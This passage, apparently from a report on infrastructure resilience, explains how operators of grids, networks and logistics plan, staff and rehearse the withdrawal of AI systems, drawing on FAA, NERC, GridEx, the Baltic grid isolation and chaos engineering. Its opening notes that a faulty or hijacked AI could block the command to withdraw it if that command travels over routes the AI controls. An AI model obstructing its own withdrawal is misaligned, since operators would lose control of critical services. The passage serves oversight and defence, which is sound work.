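Separate access matters even more when AI manages the network. If the command to withdraw the AI travels over routes the AI controls, a mistake by the AI or an attacker who has taken it over could block the command. The repair network needs its own routers and passwords, which the AI can't change. Engineers can test the repair network by disconnecting the main network at a small site and trying to reach the equipment.

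The objection to separate access is that it gives attackers another way in. Meta's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, argued after the outage that slower recovery from a rare failure was worth accepting for better everyday security. He was talking about protection against unauthorised access in general, and his argument supports guarding the repair network closely but is a weak reason not to have one. An operator can keep the connection physically switched off and require two people to turn it on, which adds minutes rather than hours to a repair.

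### Medicines, emergency calls and everything else

Operators in both sectors need to know what to carry first when capacity falls, but logistics operators can store much more of the remainder. If a warehouse receives 1,000 parcels an hour more than it can send, it has to store 8,000 parcels after eight hours, which is unpleasant but possible. If a network link receives 20 gigabits a second more than it can carry, the excess after one hour is 9,000 gigabytes, and a router can typically store only a fraction of a second's traffic. The network has to reroute the excess, make the senders slow down, or drop it. Data that arrives late is also often useless, as when a piece of a phone call arrives two seconds late.

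Some data can wait at its source, as goods can wait in a warehouse. In 2019, for example, Google's network dropped bulky, less urgent traffic to protect small, urgent messages. The table gives a suggested order of priority for each sector.

| Priority | Logistics | Communications |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Medicines, blood and medical oxygen that will soon run out | Emergency calls, and the commands that control and repair the network |
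| Carry next | Food, fuel, and parts for hospitals and utilities | Hospital and utility data, ordinary calls and text messages |
| Carry if there is room | Business orders with a fixed deadline | Web pages and low-quality video |
| Delay or refuse | Ordinary parcels and restocking | Backups, software updates and high-quality video |

"Medicines first" is too crude as a rule for goods. A hospital with ten days' stock of a drug can wait, while a shop's frozen food may spoil tonight. It is better to rank each delivery by how long it can wait:

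slack = time until the shortage causes harm − delivery time.

If a clinic will run out of insulin in three days and delivery takes one, its order has two days of slack. An order from a clinic that will run out tomorrow has no slack and goes first. Staff can work this out without software, as long as customers say when they will run out and not just that the order is urgent. The operator also has to limit how many orders can be marked urgent. If the fallback can carry a third of normal volume and customers have marked 60% of their orders urgent, staff can't use the label alone to decide which orders to send.

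Emergency calls need more than a priority rule inside the network. An operator that can't carry them should be able to switch its masts off, using the separate repair network if necessary, so that phones try another carrier. During the Rogers outage, many phones stayed connected to Rogers's masts, which still had a signal, although the core network couldn't complete a call. Without that signal, they would normally have tried a competitor's network to reach 911. Canada's main carriers agreed in September 2022 to help one another with emergency calls in a major outage.

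Priorities must also be readable without the AI. If an AI system decides which orders are urgent and keeps the ranking in its own database, staff lose the ranking when they withdraw the system. Network packets can carry a priority mark that any router can read. Similarly, a warehouse can print the latest dispatch time on every label so that staff can see which orders are urgent.

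## What should a withdrawal plan contain, and how should it be rehearsed?

The hypothetical grid operator that withdrew its AI before the evening peak already knew which plant to start, how much reserve to add and which function to take back first. A real operator has to work these out beforehand, write them down and test them. The same grid can illustrate a written plan. Its AI does five jobs (forecasting, scheduling power stations, managing congestion, controlling voltage and dispatching batteries), and its demand peaks at 9,000 megawatts.

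### A plan for one regional grid

Each item in the plan needs one owner and a target that somebody outside the owner's team can check. The targets below are illustrative.

| Item | Owner | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI functions and their dependencies | Head of control systems | Corrected within 30 days of any change |
| Record of the AI's actions | Head of control systems | Last 48 hours readable offline within 10 minutes |
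| Minimum service level | Operations director | All demand up to 8,760 MW, or 9,140 MW with eight hours' notice |
| Named decision-makers | Operations director | A decision within 10 minutes of an agreed trigger, at any hour |
| Handover steps | Shift supervisor | Staff run all five functions within seven hours; if they suspect an attack, they block the AI's direct commands within 15 minutes |
| Staff roster | Control-room manager | Four extra qualified people at their desks within two hours |
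| Demand restriction | Head of customer contracts | 470 MW less demand within an hour of the call |
| Priority users | Head of network operations | Every hospital, waterworks and telephone exchange matched to its circuit, with a check every six months |
| Supplier contacts | Contract manager | An engineer answers within 30 minutes, day or night |
| Public messages | Head of communications | First message within 30 minutes of the decision |
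| Return criteria | Chief engineer | Written evidence for every criterion before the AI regains any authority |

The inventory should list each AI function's inputs, the systems that use its output, and what replaces it. For example, the entry for battery dispatch might state that the function uses the AI's demand forecast, sends charging targets to 40 sites, and falls back to a fixed rule stored at each site. This entry shows that withdrawing the forecaster will also affect the batteries.

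The record has to contain the AI's outputs as well as its inputs. CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into large language models, so the same input can produce different responses. If part of the system uses such a model, rerunning it on yesterday's data may not reproduce yesterday's outputs.

The minimum service level follows from the earlier example, where the reserve covers the largest plant and the likely forecast error:

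highest safe demand = (local generation + imports − largest plant) / (1 + forecast error).

Without the AI, the grid can safely serve a peak of (8,300 + 1,700 − 800) / 1.05, or about 8,760 megawatts. Starting the 400-megawatt steam plant takes eight hours and raises this to about 9,140. With the steam plant running and the AI in charge, the grid could safely serve about 9,610 megawatts, so withdrawal lowers the peak by about 5%. A supervisor who compares the day's forecast with the two lower figures will know straight away whether customers have to use less.

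The roster needs 20 people to staff four desks around the clock. Each desk takes 168 hours of work a week, and one person provides about 34 after holidays, illness and training, so each desk needs five people. An operator with eight qualified people could manage the first day or two of a withdrawal but not the first fortnight.

Contracts for demand restriction need a similar allowance. If customers deliver only 85% of the reduction they promised, the operator needs contracts for about 553 megawatts to get 470. It can learn the real percentage only by calling on customers to cut their use.

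Staff can write most public messages in advance. The FAA requires each facility's contingency plan to include draft notices to pilots, complete except for little more than a date and time, and to name a second facility that can send them. The grid operator might prepare one message for neighbouring operators, one for customers with contracts and one for the public. It needs different versions for a supplier's bankruptcy and a suspected attack, because an attacker can read the public message.

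The FAA's rules also cover practical details that planners could easily overlook. If controllers will move to another building, the plan must describe its location well enough for a stranger to find it. Where relevant, the plan must also cover transport, parking, security checks and the contents of a "go bag" of equipment. A grid operator that plans to send crews to 12 substations needs the same information for each one.

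### Five stages of rehearsal

Rehearsals should start where mistakes are harmless and move to the live grid only after staff have done well at the earlier stages.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Risk | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Unclear authority, missing contacts, staff counted twice | False confidence | A real incident needs the participants |
| Simulator | Speed, mistakes, response to rare faults | Staff learn habits that suit only the simulator | Staff lose control of the simulated grid; they review what happened and start again |
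| Manual working in parallel | Quality of the staff's plans, and how long they take to write | Distraction from the real grid | An alarm goes unanswered for two minutes, or a real fault occurs |
| Live withdrawal of one function at low demand | Hidden dependencies | A small disturbance | Reserve falls below the agreed level, or anything else fails |
| Live withdrawal at normal demand | Real capacity, fatigue, problems between shifts | Customers lose supply | The same, or a line passes the load at which staff could still correct it |

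A discussion-based rehearsal takes an afternoon. A facilitator describes a scenario, and each person explains what they would do and whom they would call. It works best when people from outside the organization take part. The panel that reviewed the 2023 NATS failure found that no multi-agency rehearsal had taken place, and a discussion is the easiest way to fill that gap.

In the simulator, the operator can replay a severe storm with the AI switched off and add an unexpected second fault. Each team might have to keep the simulated grid stable through two consecutive evening peaks before it moves on. But a simulator includes only the connections its designers knew about. If nobody knows that the battery software reads the AI's forecast, the simulated batteries will keep working without the forecast.

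In parallel working, a separate team of staff writes the day's schedule without seeing the AI's. The AI's schedule still runs the grid, so engineers have to simulate the team's schedule to find out whether it would have worked. The comparison may overstate how well the team would do without the AI, because the team starts each day with a grid that the AI left in good order.

The first live test could withdraw only the forecaster, early on a Sunday in spring when demand is 5,000 megawatts. The reserve would then have to cover the loss of the largest plant plus a 5% forecast error, a total of 1,050 megawatts, and the operator has plenty of idle plant to provide it. If the battery software stops because its forecast is missing, staff can find and correct the problem with little danger to customers.

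For the test at normal demand, the operator should choose a mild weekday and start the steam plant beforehand. Staff would take over the functions in the planned order and run the grid for at least 24 hours, so that every shift takes part and hands over to the next. The AI would keep running without authority to act, ready to take back control.

A test in which the AI can return within minutes is safer than a real withdrawal, but also easier. Staff who know they have this backup may take risks they would otherwise avoid, and they won't learn how to cope when the AI can't return at all. In at least some tests, the operator should therefore rely on extra power stations for safety and rule out an early return of the AI except in an emergency.

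### What the FAA and NERC require

The FAA requires every air traffic facility to hold at least one exercise a year, simulating either ATC-Limited or ATC-Zero. A facilitator chooses a realistic trigger, such as a loss of radar, and sets it on a day with typical traffic and staffing. The script must leave out some information so that participants have to respond without it. They then work through the plan step by step, including the return to normal service.

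The facility's manager, a technician and a union representative normally take part in the exercise, along with at least one person who isn't on the crisis team. The primary support facility must also send people, and en route centers must include staff from at least one more facility in their support network. Requiring support facilities to take part is sensible, because one that has agreed to help may discover during the exercise that it can't.

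The facilitator files a report within seven days, with a timeline of every step and the lessons learned. The manager must then identify changes to the plans and training, and may not delegate this. Separately, the national command center runs drills to check that the telephone lists of the en route centers and the busiest approach facilities still work.

A real ATC-Zero event doesn't count as the year's exercise. A real outage tests only the parts of the plan used in response. Separate rules for real events require a completed report, with lessons, within 30 days of the event's end.

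FAA exercises must not affect live traffic, so they can't measure how many aircraft a facility could handle. Participants can rehearse who takes which airspace and simulate moving people and equipment, but they don't separate real aircraft at the wider spacing. The capacity figures the FAA collects for its most important facilities therefore remain estimates, even after repeated exercises.

WECC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, the British Columbia version of a NERC standard, requires grid operators to run their backup for at least two continuous hours each year and to measure how long the changeover takes. Failing to measure the changeover is a more serious violation than running the test for only 90 minutes.

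A two-hour rehearsal can reveal an expired login or a missing data link, but it is too short to show whether staff could work without AI for a month. The standard also requires that the main and backup centres not depend on each other, but both could still run the same AI.

Operators don't need a backup during planned outages of up to two weeks. A supervisor should know when such an outage is under way, because it may be a bad time to withdraw the AI.

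### GridEx

GridEx is a much larger exercise, which NERC's information-sharing centre runs every two years. The latest, GridEx VIII, took place on November 18 and 19, 2025, with a discussion among executives the next day. Graham (2025), in *GridEx VIII*, reports that more than 370 organisations took part, up from about 250 in 2023. NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* reports that the 2023 exercise involved over 15,000 people.

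The organisations worked through a simulated attack by a hostile state. Utility Dive describes one scenario in which drones attacked a nuclear plant's switchyard and a transformer station. Participants found that different government agencies gave them different guidance on what they could legally do about drones. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists another recommendation, to improve communication between the coordinators who oversee the grid and the industry council that deals with the government. These findings on authority and communication are useful, but they do not cover how much power staff could manage by hand.

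GridEx VII came closer to that question. Its scenario led participants to consider losing the data links between control centres, according to the American Public Power Association. The resulting report recommended that the industry evaluate ways to keep a basic grid running with "minimal data and manual methods". A test of AI withdrawal could adapt this scenario by keeping the data links working but removing the AI's forecasts and schedules.

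Smaller operators don't need a two-day exercise. Graham describes a shorter version with two ready-made scenarios, one physical and one cyber, and a set of discussion slides for companies with very few staff. A company could also add its own scenario in which its AI supplier announces a serious flaw.

### The Baltic grids run alone

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania carried out a live test on a far larger scale in February 2025. *Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia successfully disconnected from the Russian electricity grid*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Energy, explains that their grids had been synchronised with Russia's for decades and had depended on it to manage their frequency. On February 8 they disconnected permanently, and ran their three grids together until they joined the continental European grid the next day. AI had no known part in this, but the three countries deliberately withdrew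 from a controller that still worked.

*Baltic Power Systems Synchronisation with Continental Europe* (Kutjuns, 2025) reports that the Baltic grids ran alone from 9:09 a.m. on February 8 to 2:05 p.m. on February 9, almost 29 hours. Demand was 3,285 megawatts at the start. During the test, the operators switched power stations on and off to see how the frequency responded. A unit at Lithuania's Elektrėnai plant also disconnected without warning. The electricity supply remained stable, according to *Frequency stability tests in the Baltic countries have been successful*, a statement from Latvia's grid operator, AST.

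Kutjuns also gives the energy stored in the grids' spinning machines, 30,742 megawatt-seconds, which makes it possible to estimate how quickly a failure would have developed. If nothing else responds, the frequency of a 50-hertz grid starts to fall at

50 × lost power / (2 × stored energy)

hertz per second. Losing a 300-megawatt plant would make it fall by about 0.24 hertz every second, or a full hertz in about four seconds. No control room can react that fast, so the operators could run the test only because they already had automatic equipment to correct the frequency.

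The project took almost 20 years, and the operators trained their staff in the months before the test. By then they had six of the nine planned synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that slow changes in frequency. The whole programme was only about 70% complete, but the operators had waited for the equipment that could stop a sudden fall in frequency.

The test is limited as evidence because it took place on a weekend, when demand is usually lower, and because the grids weren't completely isolated. Undersea cables from Finland and Sweden can supply power without linking the frequencies. At one point on Saturday, AST reported about 3,200 megawatts of generation and 3,400 of demand, so about 200 megawatts must have come from outside. Switchgear Magazine's *Estonian, Latvian, and Lithuanian Power Systems Successfully Synchronised With Continental Europe* also mentions a frequency deviation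 of 0.4 hertz at noon on the first day but doesn't give the cause, which may have been one of the deliberate tests.

The Baltic operators waited more than nine months after joining the European grid before declaring the connection permanent. AST's *Continental European TSOs announce completion of synchronisation project* (2025) describes a trial period in which the operators monitored every parameter of the connection before confirming it in November. An AI system that returns after a serious fault should have a similar trial, with an end date that depends on measurements rather than on early confidence.

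### Breaking computers on purpose

Internet companies deliberately cause failures in their live systems. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. The engineers know that any server may disappear, so they design services that can keep running without it. In 2014, Amazon restarted many of the servers it rents out, including 218 of the more than 2,700 that Netflix used for one kind of database. Twenty-two didn't restart. Netflix's software replaced them automatically, and the company reported no downtime.

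Google runs a company-wide disaster exercise each year that lasts several days. Meta's drills, known as "storms", take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. In 2021, Meta had an outage in which it lost the whole backbone network connecting its data centres. Meta said that the drills had helped its engineers bring services back without overloading them, but it had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone. Similarly, an operator that has repeatedly rehearsed losing its AI forecaster may be unprepared to lose all five AI functions at once.

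| Exercise | Participants | Duration | Effect on live service | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA annual exercise | One facility and its support facilities | A walk-through; no minimum | None allowed | Lessons for the facility's own plan |
| NERC backup test | One grid operator | At least two hours a year | Staff may run the live grid from the backup | Changeover time |
| GridEx VIII | More than 370 organisations | Two days, plus a day of discussion | None | Unclear rules on drones; weak points in communication |
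| Baltic isolation | Three national grids | Almost 29 hours | Real customers throughout | Supply stayed stable despite an unplanned plant loss |
| Netflix's Chaos Monkey | One company's engineers | Repeated on working days | Real servers shut down | Services survived losing servers |

These exercises all involve equipment failures, attacks or a change of grid. They can't show how staff would perform after years of relying on AI, so an operator should also use its rehearsals to repeat any skill tests its staff took before it adopted AI.

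### Should operators test on the live service?

A live test can uncover problems that nobody thought to put in a simulator, but it can also cause the accident that the plan is meant to prevent. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion happened during a safety test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly power the cooling pumps. The grid controller in Kyiv asked the plant to delay reducing its output, so the test fell to a night shift that had not expected to run it. The reactor's power then dropped far below the level in the test plan, but the staff continued. They had also disabled several safety systems. The reactor's design was a major cause of the disaster, but a rule to abandon the test as soon as conditions left the planned range would probably have prevented it.

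Meta's 2021 outage also began with a check. The command that disconnected the backbone was meant to measure how much spare capacity it had.

A live test is worth the risk only if it adds enough to the safer rehearsals. Suppose a one-day test at normal demand costs the grid operator $200,000 in fuel and staff time and has a 0.1% chance of causing a $50m blackout, which adds an expected $50,000. The operator expects to withdraw its AI once in ten years, and a failed withdrawal would cost $188m, as in the earlier example. If an untested plan fails 20% of the time and an annual live test reduces this to 5%, the test avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.15 × $188m, or about $2.8m a year, at an expected cost of $250,000.

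But a live-tested plan should be compared with one that staff have already practised in a simulator and in parallel. If those rehearsals have reduced the chance of failure to 7%, the live test removes only another two percentage points.

| Chance of failure without the live test | Chance with it | Expected benefit per year | Cost if the test has a 0.1% chance of a blackout | Cost if the chance is 0.4% |
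|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | $2.8m | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| 7% | 5% | $376,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |

In the second row, a slightly more dangerous test is no longer worthwhile. Nobody knows these percentages, so the calculation can't settle the argument, but it does show that the disagreement is mostly about how many faults remain after simulator testing. For a new AI system whose outputs feed other software, many could remain, so the case for a careful live test is strong. After several live tests have found nothing new, the next one is worth less.

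Another objection is that the operator chooses to run the test while customers bear most of the risk. Somebody who depends on a ventilator at home could lose far more from the test than they would gain from a better withdrawal plan. The operator should therefore get its regulator's approval, warn vulnerable customers and agree beforehand to pay for any damage. It should also give an observer the power to stop the test, because the people running it will want to finish.

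The risk of a live rehearsal also varies between services. A parcel company can withdraw its route planner on an ordinary weekday and accept some late deliveries. A railway could run its emergency timetable on a quiet Sunday, with a few weeks' notice to passengers. The FAA's ban on affecting live traffic is much easier to defend, because aircraft can't stop while controllers fix a mistake. For AI that acts within milliseconds, engineers should test the automatic fallback at a single site before trying it elsewhere.

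Some live tests require almost no extra downtime. When a supplier installs a new version of the AI, the old one may have to stop for an hour anyway. The operator can have staff do the job during that hour and measure the results, instead of pausing the work or holding the last settings.

### Measuring readiness

Five measurements from a rehearsal would be more useful than a report that it "went well" to a supervisor who has to decide whether to withdraw the AI tonight.

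| Measure | How to count it | Target for the example grid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | From the first sign of the trigger to the order | 10 minutes |
| Time to stable operation | From the order until staff have kept the grid within agreed limits for an hour | Eight hours, or two if staff suspect an attack |
| Share of normal throughput | Highest demand staff can safely serve, divided by the figure with AI | 95% |
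| Errors | Wrong instructions per 100, including those that a colleague caught | Fewer than 1, and none that reaches equipment |
| Time to clear the backlog | From the AI's return until postponed work is back to normal | 30 days |

Decision time should be measured from when the evidence first appears on a screen, not from when somebody notices it. Otherwise, a team that overlooks an alarm for half an hour and then acts within five minutes will seem quick. Stable operation should also be defined in numbers. For this grid, it might mean that supply and demand stay within 100 megawatts of each other and that no line exceeds 85% of its limit.

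Counting the errors that colleagues caught gives managers an earlier warning than counting harmful errors, which should be rare. This works only if staff can report mistakes without punishment. Managers should also look at speed and errors together, since skill research suggests that people who are out of practice lose accuracy before they lose speed.

If a grid operator postpones ten maintenance jobs a day during a two-week withdrawal, it will end up with a backlog of 140. If crews can then do 12 jobs a day while ten new ones keep arriving, clearing the backlog will take 70 days, more than twice the target. To meet the target, the operator would have to hire extra crews or postpone fewer jobs. Planners could easily miss this problem in a one-day rehearsal, which would postpone only ten jobs, so they have to calculate the effect of a longer withdrawal.

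An operator shouldn't average the five measurements into one score. A team that decides in four minutes but can serve only 60% of demand isn't ready, even if its average score is high. Managers should record the slowest team's results as well as the typical ones, because they can't choose who will be on shift during a real withdrawal.

Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a plan works. If a plan has passed all five of its annual tests, its chance of failing could still be as high as 45% (with 95% confidence, treating the tests as independent). Operators can't run hundreds of live tests, so they should record how close each test came to a limit. Five tests that staff finished with two hours to spare are much more reassuring than five they finished with two minutes to spare.

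Rehearsal results also go out of date. NERC's standard requires operators to update their backup plans within 60 days of a change to any part of them, and the operator of an AI-run grid could follow the same rule. The operator should run at least a simulator session after any new model version, the loss of several experienced planners or the arrival of a large new factory. If the operator has given the AI a new function, the operator should repeat the live test of that function at low demand before relying on the plan again.
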